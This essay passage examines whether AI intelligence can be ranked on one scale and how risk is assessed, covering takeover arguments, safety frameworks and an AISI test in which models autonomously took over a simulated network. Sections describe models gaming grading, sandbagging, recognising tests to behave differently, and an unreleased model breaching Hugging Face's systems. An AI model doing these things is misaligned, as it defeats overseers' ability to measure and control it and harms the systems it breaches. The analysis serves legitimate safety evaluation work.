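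Chang also holds that every comparison needs a respect in which the things are better or worse. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, but Talentlessi might still have been the better cook. Intelligence can serve as such a respect only if the speaker can say roughly what it includes. If it means solving a wide range of problems, a raven ranks above a pocket calculator, even though the calculator is much better at arithmetic and there is no common unit for comparing arithmetic with finding hidden food.

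A profile can identify such cases without an exact set of weights. Suppose that system D scores (20, 4.5). It doesn't dominate B, which scores (5, 5), because it is slightly worse on the second ability. But D has the higher total whenever the first ability has more than about 3% of the weight, or about 5% after taking square roots of the scores. Anyone who gives the first ability more weight than that can rank D above B on either scale. A and B are harder to rank because their order changes at 43% on one scale and 52% on the other, and a reasonable person could choose a weight on either side of those values.

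The bee and the language model are more like A and B, because different reasonable purposes give opposite weights to their abilities. Chang might say that the two are on a par. That would be a comparison, but it wouldn't place them in a single ranking, since an ordinary bee and one that navigates slightly better could both be on a par with the same model.

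## Is a more intelligent system always more dangerous?

Some of the best-known warnings about AI seem to depend on a single ranking of intelligence that runs from animals through people to machines. On this view, people should fear whatever ranks above them. If no such ranking exists, the warnings are either mistaken or need restating.

### The argument from the ladder

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, wrote that people in everyday life picture intelligence as a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues far to the right. He places the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts and differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's.

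The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* In his picture, AI starts at zero and, after many years of hard work, reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot". It doesn't stop at the human level, and moments later it passes the physicist Ed Witten.

The argument has three premises:

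1. Minds lie on one scale of intelligence.
2. Machines will pass the human point on that scale. Bostrom's reasons are physical. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second and a transistor switches billions of times. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse.
3. Whatever is higher on the scale gains power over whatever is lower. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on people than on chimpanzees.

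It follows that machines will gain power over people, but to conclude that this would be a disaster, one also has to say what they would do with it. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's 2006 warning against skipping this step. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect giant cheesecakes unless it has a motive to bake them. Bostrom supplies this step with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In one of his examples, which he calls cartoons, an AI whose goal is to make people smile takes over the world and puts electrodes in their faces.

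The two pictures measure slightly different things. Yudkowsky's distances are differences in brain design. Bostrom points out that relatively minor changes in design separate Witten from Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 word-like symbols, and that those changes led from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. If small changes in design can change ability this much, the short distance between the village idiot and Einstein on Yudkowsky's line doesn't show that a machine would cross it quickly.

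Bostrom also had the order of the stations wrong, as Moravec did in his forecast, since language models wrote essays before any robot could match a mouse. Bostrom was more accurate about speed, at least in mathematics. Around 2020, language models failed many school word problems, and by 2026 they were solving open research problems. Six years is longer than a few moments, but it is short compared with the decades of AI research before it.

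### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He challenged readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is otherwise dim by human standards. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not superior to them.

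In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten agreed that intelligence may have many dimensions but argued that "smarter than humans" still has a meaning. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better player than he is. A machine could similarly be better than people on every dimension of intelligence. Felten expected machines to pass people gradually, one dimension after another.

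A reader replied to Felten that nobody has a list of the skills that make up intelligence, as everyone does for a centre fielder. This is a fair complaint about the word "intelligence", but it matters less for danger, because the relevant list is shorter. A machine that wanted to keep people from switching it off would need to be good at things like planning, deception and breaking into computers, but not at remembering where acorns are buried or judging wine.

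Kelly also argued from engineering that no design can be best at everything, because improving one feature worsens another. That is true when resources are fixed, but developers keep adding more. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the AGI score, so trade-offs hadn't prevented broad progress. He also observed that although machines as a class surpass every human physical feat, no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is correct, but a machine can be dangerous without beating people at everything. An unarmed person can't stop a tank, even though the tank can't swim or climb a ladder.

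Kevin Kelly's most useful objection is to "thinkism", the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. Nobody can cure cancer just by reading the literature and thinking hard, because the missing facts have to come from experiments, and cells take time to grow. A superintelligent machine would face the same delays. How much these delays protect people depends on the task. Designing a new weapon might take years of tests, but finding a flaw in software mostly takes thought and a copy of the software, and the tests run in seconds.

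Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) update the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, arguing that any single score would depend on arbitrary weights. They expect AI to remain "strange", with the same system showing superhuman insight and making surprising errors. This weakens the case for a single ranking, but it doesn't make AI look safer. If such systems are normal, a model that fails a child's puzzle may still excel at something dangerous, and an assessor who expects abilities to develop in the same order as in humans could miss it.

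Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest", which is a condition on many abilities at once and doesn't require a single ladder of intelligence. He also notes that bats already beat people at interpreting sonar and calculators beat us at arithmetic. Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote other passages from the same book in which machines start below a single "human baseline", reach it and go on rising. Kelly's objection applies more to those passages than to the definition.

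### Power is something else

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds by intelligence, we could still doubt that more intelligent minds gain power over less intelligent ones. Bostrom's evidence is essentially one case, the power of humans over other animals. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. The physicist Ed Witten, for example, is widely considered exceptionally intelligent, but he holds no political office.

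*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on a proposal to unpack intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but people today can cross oceans in a few hours and dam rivers. Tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions account for most of the difference. A person dropped alone into a forest has the same brain but much less power, and might do no better there than a chimpanzee.

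On this view, a more capable model becomes powerful only when somebody connects it to something like a bank account or a power station. In an interview that the Carnegie Endowment summarises, Kapoor said that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the pair's later restatement, describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy a system. People can intervene at many points in that chain. For example, a hospital can let a model suggest a prescription but require a doctor to sign it.

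The distinction seems right, but whether it is comforting depends on how people make those choices. If a company's competitors let AI agents spend money and change software without approval, the company has a reason to do the same. Once an organisation depends on a system, it may find the permission hard to withdraw. Bostrom raised this in his talk when he asked where the off switch for the internet is. A capable system might also influence the choice, by behaving well only until it has access or by persuading someone to grant it.

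Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Because this prediction is about one ability, experiments can test it without deciding whether the persuader is more intelligent than its audience. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, capability leads to power more directly than their account allows.

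### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that a superintelligent machine would be out of human control and that intelligence can go with any goal. But they object to combining the two claims, arguing that "intelligence" means something different in each.

The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good ways to reach a given goal. People with general intelligence can ask whether a goal is worth having. An adult beating a small child at chess may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that a superintelligence with this ability would keep a monstrous goal.

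Müller and Cannon also test the argument with instrumental intelligence alone. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go, but it is not a threat because it has no information about anything outside the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that a system able to think of all that would not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

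The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI could question its goal and still keep it. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard for "better", and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It would usually conclude that keeping its goal produces more paperclips.

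The paperclip maker might still change its goal if doing so would result in more paperclips. In another of his examples, a stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker compares the outcomes and rewrites its goal. So a machine can reflect on its goals and revise them using only instrumental intelligence, and both halves of the argument can use "intelligence" in that sense.

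Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it compelled the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold but doesn't rule it out, so he lowers his estimate of the risk, though not to zero. Even if they do hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour keeping them alive.

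Häggström's argument is stronger on the logic, but Müller and Cannon's question about AlphaGo still deserved an answer, because skill in one game is no evidence of skill outside it. Language models now provide part of the answer, because they can discuss Go, write software and explain how bank transfers work, so their abilities are not limited to one game. None of this requires ranking systems on a single scale. Häggström himself calls intelligence multidimensional and treats "more intelligent" as meaning dominance across those dimensions. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

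### Restating the worry

Even on the short list of relevant abilities, a system doesn't need to match or beat people at every one to be dangerous, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose there are only two ways to take over a company's network. Breaking in requires a score of 8 for hacking and 5 for planning. Talking an employee into handing over a password requires 9 for persuasion and 4 for planning.

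A system with a higher average score can be less dangerous. Suppose system A scores 8 for hacking, 3 for persuasion and 5 for planning, an average of 5.3, and can break in by hacking. System B scores 7, 8 and 9, an average of 8, but falls just short of being able to break in by either hacking or persuasion.

There is some truth in the idea that more intelligent systems are more dangerous. If a system improves at some abilities and loses none, it can still do all the harm it could do before, and it may be able to do more. But the improvement can also make harm less likely, because many harms are accidents. A driverless car that gets better at recognising pedestrians runs over fewer of them.

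In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger define a dangerous kind of AI without reference to intelligence. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed they should. A prepotent system need not be superintelligent. It might copy itself very quickly or be unusually good at influencing people, but be mediocre at many other things.

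"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" argues that people are fragile. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and a supply of food, and most large changes to the planet would take away at least one of these. A prepotent system, meaning one that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop, would therefore probably be deadly unless someone had taken care to make it safe, whatever it was trying to do. The "probably" is the weak step, because developers don't pick a system's effects at random from all possible changes to the Earth, so the share of those changes that would kill us isn't the chance that a real system would. But the argument does explain how a machine could be lethal without hostility, much as people have wiped out species they never thought about.

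"Prepotent" describes an outcome, so the term can be used without ranking minds. But the definition alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular system would be unstoppable. An assessor also has to know what the system can do, what it has access to and how well people could respond.

Current warnings can be read the same way. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of helping people, and models are learning to exploit the grading.

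That mechanism doesn't depend on a single ranking of minds. A student can learn to exploit a lazy examiner by noticing which mistakes go unmarked, without being cleverer than the examiner. A takeover requires much more than gaming grades, including enough skill at deception, planning and hacking to defeat people trying to regain control. Those are separate abilities, and someone who rejects every overall ranking of minds can still ask how fast each is improving. The date does depend on a forecast of AI progress, but forecasters can base it on trends among language models, where a general score works fairly well, without ranking the models against chimpanzees.

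Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. This sounds more like the ladder view, but it also makes sense under Bostrom's definition if he means that machines will soon outperform people in nearly every domain.

### Harm without a mind

Viruses show that something can be dangerous without being intelligent. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Outside a cell, the virus doesn't move itself, sense anything or use energy. It has no cognition even under broad definitions such as Lyon's, which includes bacteria.

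A virus does damage by copying itself, which requires no intelligence. If every infected person infects three others and each round of infections takes five days, the twentieth round comes after 100 days and adds 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, new cases. Real epidemics slow down as people recover or avoid one another.

A pathogen can destroy whole species. In 2019 Scheele and colleagues linked a skin fungus to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of 90 of them. Other researchers have questioned how well the data support those totals, but nobody doubts that the fungus has been disastrous for frogs. It reached new continents largely because people moved infected animals.

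Software can spread like this too. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that could do almost nothing except copy itself from one computer to another. It sometimes installed itself on machines that already had it, so copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

These cases show that a more intelligent thing is not always more dangerous. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than the smallpox virus but much less of a threat to humanity. The cases also show that "it isn't really intelligent" is a poor reason to call a system safe, particularly if the system can copy itself.

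Intelligence may still add to danger even though some simple systems cause harm, just as weapons are dangerous even though earthquakes kill people without them. Not every simple program is a threat, either. Similarly, most microbes never hurt anyone, and the ones that do depend on a host with the right weaknesses.

The eradication of smallpox shows how a mind could make a threat harder to stop. Health workers looked for cases, then vaccinated the people around each patient to keep the virus from spreading. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The virus couldn't notice the campaign, hide from it or attack the vaccine factories. Influenza does evade vaccines, but only because random mutations sometimes allow it to, and researchers can update the vaccine in response.

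Bostrom's best reason for fearing a superintelligence is that it could anticipate our attempts to stop it. He says chimpanzees have never managed to switch humanity off because people anticipate threats and plan around them. A machine that could plan around our actions in the same way would be harder to stop than any virus, even if its other abilities were poor.

Intelligence can also increase the danger from pathogens. Someone who wants to start an epidemic may lack only the knowledge to grow a virus or make it spread more easily. An AI system that supplied that knowledge would add to the danger even if it had no goals of its own and was worse than a bee at navigation.

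## How can risk be assessed from uneven abilities?

Regulators and AI developers have to decide which systems need extra testing and safeguards, even though systems can't be ranked on a single scale. Some use one size threshold for all systems, regardless of what each system is good at. Others set a separate limit for each dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

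### A single trigger

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use them.

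Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before they start it, so a trigger based on computation can apply before there is a model to test. Nobody has to predict which abilities will be dangerous. The trigger also works even if a model deliberately does badly on tests, because its behavior doesn't change how much computation went into training it.

The trigger is much less useful for telling large models apart. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice the threshold amount of computation. The leading models of late 2026 are almost certainly above the threshold too, and they could do far more damage than GPT-4. The trigger can also miss capable models that take little computation to train. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a model as able as GPT-4 would take about 1.25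 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, an eighth of the threshold. The trigger also doesn't count improvements made after training, such as the two settings that raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### A threshold for each domain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a capability threshold as a point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Most developers' safety policies center on these thresholds, though the leading companies use them in different ways.

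Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. If a model reaches "High" in a domain, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to The Decoder, the framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

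Safeguards during development matter because an unreleased model can do damage. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered that breach. OpenAI said at the time that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used the Critical threshold to rate a new model in November.

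Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has "critical" levels and lower "tracked" ones. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level leads to an assessment and some safeguards while a risk is significant but not yet critical. This makes it less likely that a model will go straight from no scrutiny to an emergency.

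Anthropic has moved furthest from a simple list of limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the policy originally matched each level of ability with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 added regular Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. The current version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and also provides for outside review of these reports. The policy still has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological or chemical weapons.

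Domain thresholds can catch a system that is dangerous in one way and mediocre in every other. Their main weakness is that somebody has to think of the domain and find a way to test it. OpenAI's framework lists autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, among its "research categories", for which the company had not yet worked out good tests.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The thresholds also change, and a developer that writes its own limits can loosen them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July. One version sensibly clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant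 overall progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers.

### A simulated break-in

Hacking is a good test of the two designs because the ability changed so fast in 2026. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier simulations contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

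| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

According to the abstract of AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether models could find and use a way in on their own. No person helped the models during the runs.

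Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. The network had automated protection but no human or AI to notice an intruder and respond (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

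Other conditions are harder to classify. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer people to make mistakes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models had no internet access.

The test therefore doesn't establish that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-guarded company. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence of a large change, since Sol faced the same network and never succeeded. Sol's failure is weaker evidence about the limits of its ability, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI describes its results as a lower bound.

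### Which trigger noticed the change?

All three models are almost certainly above the computation threshold. The threshold would have given regulators a reason to demand tests of each one, which is useful, but not a reason to worry more about one than another.

OpenAI's domain threshold did pick up the change. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or invent and carry out a complete attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach it. AISI's results three months later support that rating.

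It is less clear that a general index would have been enough. GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index until November, so it did score higher than earlier models. But models set new records often, and the index doesn't show the score at which they can take over a network like Zero Energy. Finding that score would have required results from models above and below it, and no model had succeeded before the Astra models.

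Long tasks make the problem worse. The Last Ones, an easier AISI attack simulation, has 32 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't retry would finish about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. An index built mostly from short tasks might show only a small gain, even though the chance of completing the attack had nearly quadrupled. Real models can retry steps, so these exact figures don't apply to them, but small gains in reliability can still greatly change what they can finish.

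Tests that give partial credit are more informative for assessing risk than pass-or-fail tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished, but its average of 16 steps showed that models were getting close.

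Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar partial scores for the newer models on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never took over Zero Energy, solved 17% of the hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%. Sol solved about the same share of the easy challenges, 14%, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to which challenges it could solve.

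Even specialists in the domain were surprised. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. Domain tests detected the new ability quickly once the models existed, but they didn't predict when it would appear.

### A harm with three steps

AISI tested models working alone. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although a person steering them might well have improved the results. This omission matters more when a model's abilities are uneven, because a person may be able to do the parts the model can't.

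Suppose causing some harm takes three steps, all of which must succeed. System A succeeds at each of the first two steps 95% of the time and at the third only 20% of the time. System B succeeds at each step 70% of the time, so both systems average 70%. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, multiplying the three chances gives A an 18% chance of completing all the steps and B a 34% chance. B is therefore more dangerous, as long as both systems work alone.

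Now let a person who always succeeds do the third step.

| Who does the work | Chance of completing all three steps |
|---|---|
| A alone | 18% |
| B alone | 34% |
| A, with a person doing the third step | 90% |
| B, with a person doing the third step | 49% |
| A for the first two steps, B for the third | 63% |

The order reverses by a wide margin. A becomes more dangerous than B once its human helper succeeds at the third step more than about 38% of the time, which is far less reliable than B is at that step. In the last row, B takes the helper's place, so no person is needed. An assessor who tested the two systems separately would record 18% and 34%, and miss that anyone with access to both has a 63% chance of success.

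Assessors should therefore judge a system's abilities together with the people and tools that can fill its gaps. They would list the steps needed to cause a particular harm, measure the system on each, and then ask who or what could do the steps it fails. The system's weakness at a step offers real protection if the step requires a skill that only a few hundred people have, but none if a courier or a free program could do it.

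OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking could miss a system like A because it is based on what a model can do without human help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes the lower, High threshold for focusing on automation, since AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. The Critical threshold still makes sense for attacks that need no human help, but an assessor should also test people with and without the model.

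Tools raise a similar issue. At Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating an AI system together with its built-in tools, because a test of the bare model wouldn't represent what people actually use. They acknowledge that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This isn't a problem for measuring risk, because tools add to the harm someone can do with the model. It is harder to account for tools that attackers can add later and the tester never tried, so even a test of the whole system may understate what it can eventually do.

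### Copying and speed

Some of what makes an AI system dangerous has no close human counterpart. A person who can pick locks can't be duplicated, but anyone with enough computers and access to a model that can break into a network can run a hundred copies of it at once. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $16,800 at its median cost.

Copies can make up for a low success rate. If ten copies of system A each attempt the whole three-step chain, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

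1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 86%

This is much higher than B's 34% for a single attempt. But copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses. If whatever stops one copy stops all ten, the chance stays at 18%. Repeated failures may also alert the defenders.

A profile based on human abilities, such as ADeLe, has no obvious place for copying, because no one does it at level 1 or level 5. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that people lack. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it for all ten. A self-driving car fails if it recognises a pedestrian correctly but two seconds too late.

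Assessors can record hours, dollars and the number of copies someone could run, none of which requires a human scale. For example, both Astra models took over Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one needed less than half the money and about a third of the time, so defenders would have much less time to react to it.

### What a system tends to do

A system's ability to do something is different from its tendency to do it. Two models might be equally good at hacking, but one might refuse to attack a hospital while the other agrees. AISI turned off the safeguards in its test to measure ability, so the results don't show how often the public versions would refuse.

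In the usual statistical models, more ability never makes an AI model worse at a task, but a tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. An AI model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

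They describe this with two S-shaped curves multiplied together. If *θ* is the strength of a tendency, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the "ideal band" for a task, the chance of success is

*A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), the same curve that the Epoch index uses. The steepness *a* is larger for narrow bands, and the constant *A* makes the chance 100% in the middle of the band. For the gamble, the band for caution runs from −3 to 1. With a starting steepness of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and one at 3 only about 4%. If there is no upper limit, the last curve drops out and the formula becomes the ordinary ability formula.

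Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of language models. They pushed the models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies: attitude to risk, sociability, preference for red or blue, and readiness to give opinions on things the model doesn't know. The questions were easy, so that a lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. Tendencies measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either alone.

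This is good evidence that tendencies need their own measurements, but it is far from a safety test. A preference for red is harmless, and the tendencies that worry people most may appear very rarely. A model that did something dangerous once in a million conversations would have a 99% chance of answering 10,000 test questions without doing it, but would do it about ten times a day if it had ten million conversations daily.

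Tendencies may also be easier to change than abilities, and the same experiment depended on being able to shift them. Someone who stole a model could try to retrain it to stop refusing, and it would still be skilled at hacking. A tendency to refuse is therefore a reason to worry less about a model that its developer controls, but a much weaker reason if the model could be stolen.

### Models that recognise tests

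Tests of a model's tendencies are reliable only if the model behaves in them as it does elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently. Suppose that a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. Testers would see the shortcut in only 1% of their trials.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limits of its analysis that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and may be better at acting covertly. Both possibilities matter because the report's overall argument rests partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

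A model that recognises a test can also lower its ability scores by doing badly on purpose. Researchers call this "sandbagging", and OpenAI's framework lists it among the risks that still lack adequate tests. The Astra models' success is solid evidence of ability because a model can't fake taking over a network. Failure on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of inability, unless testers have also tried to draw the ability out with training, better tools and more time.

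Developers can make tests more realistic or monitor models in actual use. Monitoring avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it may detect a harmful tendency only after harm has begun.

### Keeping a general index as an early warning

Domain tests are better evidence of a particular danger, but a general index can help people decide when to run them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of broader improvements in programming and working independently. If that is right, a jump in a general score is a reason to test for dangerous abilities even when the developer never trained for them. It might also be a reason to look at a domain that isn't yet on any list of things to test.

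An index can also help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Suppose a model's other results predict a score of 70% on a biology test, but it scores 20%. The model may have an uneven profile, its developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, or the model may be sandbagging. Testers can use the gap to decide what to investigate, whereas the 20% alone might look reassuring.

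Some decisions also depend more on the overall pace of AI development than on any one ability. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A general index can reasonably track that pace among language models.

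This reasoning assumes only that language models' abilities tend to rise together, which may stop being true. It doesn't rely on the ladder argument that more intelligent things gain power over less intelligent ones. Anthropic's Risk Report warns that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and a steady index might give no warning of this. A rising score should therefore lead to more domain tests, but a low or steady score shouldn't be a reason to cancel them. A small program that designs viruses might have no score because it can't attempt most of the benchmarks in a general index, yet it could be more dangerous than the top-scoring model.
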